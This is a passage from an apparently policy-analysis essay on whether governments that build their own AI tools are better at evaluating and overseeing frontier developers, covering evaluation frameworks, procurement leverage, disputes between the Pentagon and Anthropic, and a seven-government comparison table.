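The evidence that service teams use Inspect is no stronger. The Department for Business and Trade only named Inspect as an example of what it might add to its version of Redbox. The AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* reports that "other government institutions" have adopted Inspect for their own evaluations, but doesn't name any. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that Inspect's users include several other national safety institutes. Most of the documented sharing is therefore between evaluators.

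Departments that build AI would have good reason to use Inspect. Apollo Research, a specialist in testing models, gave up its own framework after trying Inspect for three months, because some of Inspect's features would have taken it months to build. A department with two engineers would save proportionately more time. AISI's playbook also covers the systems around the tests, including one between staff and the companies' models that records every call and controls the cost. A department that offers its officials a choice of models needs a very similar system.

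If these tools spread, the builders will have gained more from the evaluators than the evaluators have gained from them. All the builders can offer in return is their records of real use. DBT's archive can add to what AISI knows from hacking exercises by showing how models behave when an official is in a hurry.

Computing power is easier to share. A state can't run a closed model on its own machines unless the developer provides the weights, but it can run the largest open-weight models if it has a supercomputer. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) note in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* that a government with substantial public computing can support independent testing directly. Japan's ABCI 3.0, for example, has 6,128 Nvidia H200 chips. They also warn that a machine's size doesn't show who may use it. Governments mostly bought such machines for research, not for in-house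 chatbots.

### Judging AI that the state has promoted

A government that has praised its own AI in public may not want to hear that it works badly. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe Eticas's audit of a national system in Latin America that scores 3.9 million children for their risk of needing welfare services. The auditors found that in practice it detected poverty, and that it often scored children who were unlike any in its training data. They delivered their report in March 2020, and nobody has published it. A second audit, of a national system for matching jobseekers to vacancies, also remains unpublished.

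Britain's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence has been more open. It published lessons from closing Redbox and reported mixed results from using Consult, its consultation tool, on 800 responses about digital inclusion. The tool found the main themes faster, but officials still had to read every response to write the full report. However, the unit judged Consult too generously in its largest evaluation, where reviewers started from the tool's answers. Its staff are willing to report disappointing results, but they still benefit from having someone outside the unit check their method.

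Most in-house tools run on frontier developers' models, so a government that builds its own tools may still have a stake in how those models are judged. If AISI found a grave flaw in the model inside a tool that a minister had just launched, the finding would embarrass the minister, who might prefer to fix it quietly. A government that had bought the company's chatbot would have the same problem. In both cases, this is a reason not to let whoever runs the tools control the evaluators' budget or publications. GAO has that kind of independence because it answers to Congress, and it published damaging results about four chatbots that the federal government had negotiated to buy.

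### What a large customer can demand

A government with its own chat tool can refuse to overpay for a commercial one. But the tool won't help the government get access to an unreleased model, because a state can find out what a model such as Mythos 5.1 does only by testing that model, not a substitute.

Having alternative models could matter more when a state wants to penalise a company. The Pentagon took about seven months to remove Claude from its systems. If a country's benefit offices depended on one model, its ministers would hesitate before ordering the developer to withdraw it. They would hesitate less if the government could switch models quickly. Writing its own applications can give a government that ability, but so can buying from several vendors.

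Developers want government business. While NNSA was testing Claude, Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) described AI companies as racing to win government contracts. Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (August 2026) reported that technology companies were pitching safety measures to the White House to keep getting federal contracts. A government could use this interest openly by refusing to buy any model that its evaluators haven't tested. Prabhakar and colleagues list procurement rules among the ways a state can set expectations for companies. The drawback of such a rule is that the government's own staff would wait longer for new models.

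A customer uses its influence to get what it wants, which may not be safety. The Pentagon tried to use its position to remove Anthropic's restrictions on Claude, which Defense Secretary Hegseth described to Congress as a source of national security risks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk*. OpenAI then offered to supply the Pentagon's classified network. Its chief executive said its agreement also prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, so it is unclear how much freedom the Pentagon gained by changing suppliers.

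The quarrel also reached people working on safety. Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, reported in March that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology. The department includes NNSA, Anthropic's partner on the nuclear classifier, and Lawrence Livermore, a laboratory that had expanded its use of Claude, according to Anthropic's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise*. Anthropic could have kept the classifier running without NNSA, but it would have lacked anyone with the secret knowledge needed to check it. When one department is both a developer's customer and its tester, a dispute over sales can damage the testing.

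The opposite worry is that a government which depends on a company will be reluctant to restrain it. The best evidence so far, from June 2026, is mixed. The US government suspended Anthropic's two newest models and then asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, although federal agencies used both companies' products. Neither restriction lasted long. Transformer reported that the Treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Public accounts don't show how much the economy, the company's other customers or the government's own needs mattered to them. The government was also already fighting Anthropic in court, so the suspension is a poor guide to how it would treat a supplier it liked.

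Being a large customer did not get every American agency early access. AISI had tested two versions of Mythos Preview by June 2026. *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, got full access to the model only that month. At that point, the White House had not set clear rules for how CISA should use it.

### Seven governments compared

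The table lists the building of AI alongside each part of oversight. The entries on law in Singapore and Japan come from Prabhakar and colleagues, who compared written policies as of August 2026. An entry of "None known" does not rule out private arrangements.

| Government | In-house building | Vendor dependence | Evaluator strength | Early access to models | Legal power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
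| United Kingdom | Many applications, mostly on companies' models | High for models | Strongest published record | Yes, by goodwill; interrupted in September 2026 | Can't demand a model or stop a release |
| United States | Many agency tools, though the big chatbots are bought | High, but spread over several suppliers | Skilled but small centre, with help from nuclear and intelligence agencies | Yes, by voluntary agreement with five developers | No general AI law, but used export controls to stop two models |
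| European Union | Not part of the AI Office's testing work | Most leading models come from elsewhere | Large office, much of it legal and policy staff; buys in technical help | Can demand access to models on its market | Strongest, with fines |
| France | Albert and a shared interface to models | Lower, because it holds open weights | National institute | None known | Through the EU |
| Singapore | Pair, AIBots and the SEA-LION models | Partly reduced by its own regional models | Co-led an international test of AI agents | None known | Mostly non-binding guidance |
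| Japan | Gennai, with specialised applications | Uses several companies' models | National institute | None known | Guidance, requests for information and publicity, without penalties |
| Switzerland | Apertus, trained from scratch | Low where Apertus is good enough | No frontier tester known | None known | Outside the EU's AI Act |

Switzerland has built more of its own AI system than any of the others, but has no known body for testing frontier models. Britain has the strongest published testing record, although its in-house teams mostly write software that uses companies' models. The EU gained its legal power through legislation, independently of its own AI projects. Singapore best fits the claim that building in-house helps oversight, since it trains models, builds tools for its officials and has testers who work with other countries. However, nothing in the public record shows that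 the builders' experience made those testers good.

The United States and Britain both got early access to frontier models without offering a rival product. The United States has it because the developers are American and have reasons to cooperate with their own government. Britain has it because AISI started early, finds flaws that are useful for the companies to know about, and has so far stayed on good terms with them.

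Britain's remaining weaknesses are mostly legal. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* listed ten gaps in the country's arrangements for AI safety, including the lack of statutory powers to get access to models or halt their deployment. The list does not include a shortage of experience in building AI. However, this committee of MPs was looking mainly for things that government and Parliament could change by law, so it was likely to find legal gaps. It also wrote that the government can't manage AI safety unless it assembles people with the right skills.

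Seven cases are too few to establish whether building in-house helps a state oversee frontier developers. Rankings of these governments by how much they build and by how well they evaluate would have to match closely, with a correlation of about 0.79, before chance became an unlikely explanation. The cases also aren't independent, since France comes under the EU's law and Britain helped several other countries set up their institutes, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri.

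Other differences between governments could hide a real effect of building, or make it look as if there is one when there isn't. Rich governments can afford both builders and evaluators, so the two might appear together even if neither helps the other. A small country may build a model but leave frontier testing to its allies. British ministers made frontier safety a priority in 2023, before they had any in-house AI to learn from. Governments also publish much more about their successful projects than about which staff moved between them.

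Staff records would be better evidence than comparisons between countries. AISI and its American counterpart could report how many of their technical staff had previously built AI for a public body, and which tests those people later designed. If former builders designed many of the best tests of AI agents but few of the best chemistry tests, that would support the idea that people learn to evaluate AI by building it, within the limits that Cohen and Levinthal set in 1990.
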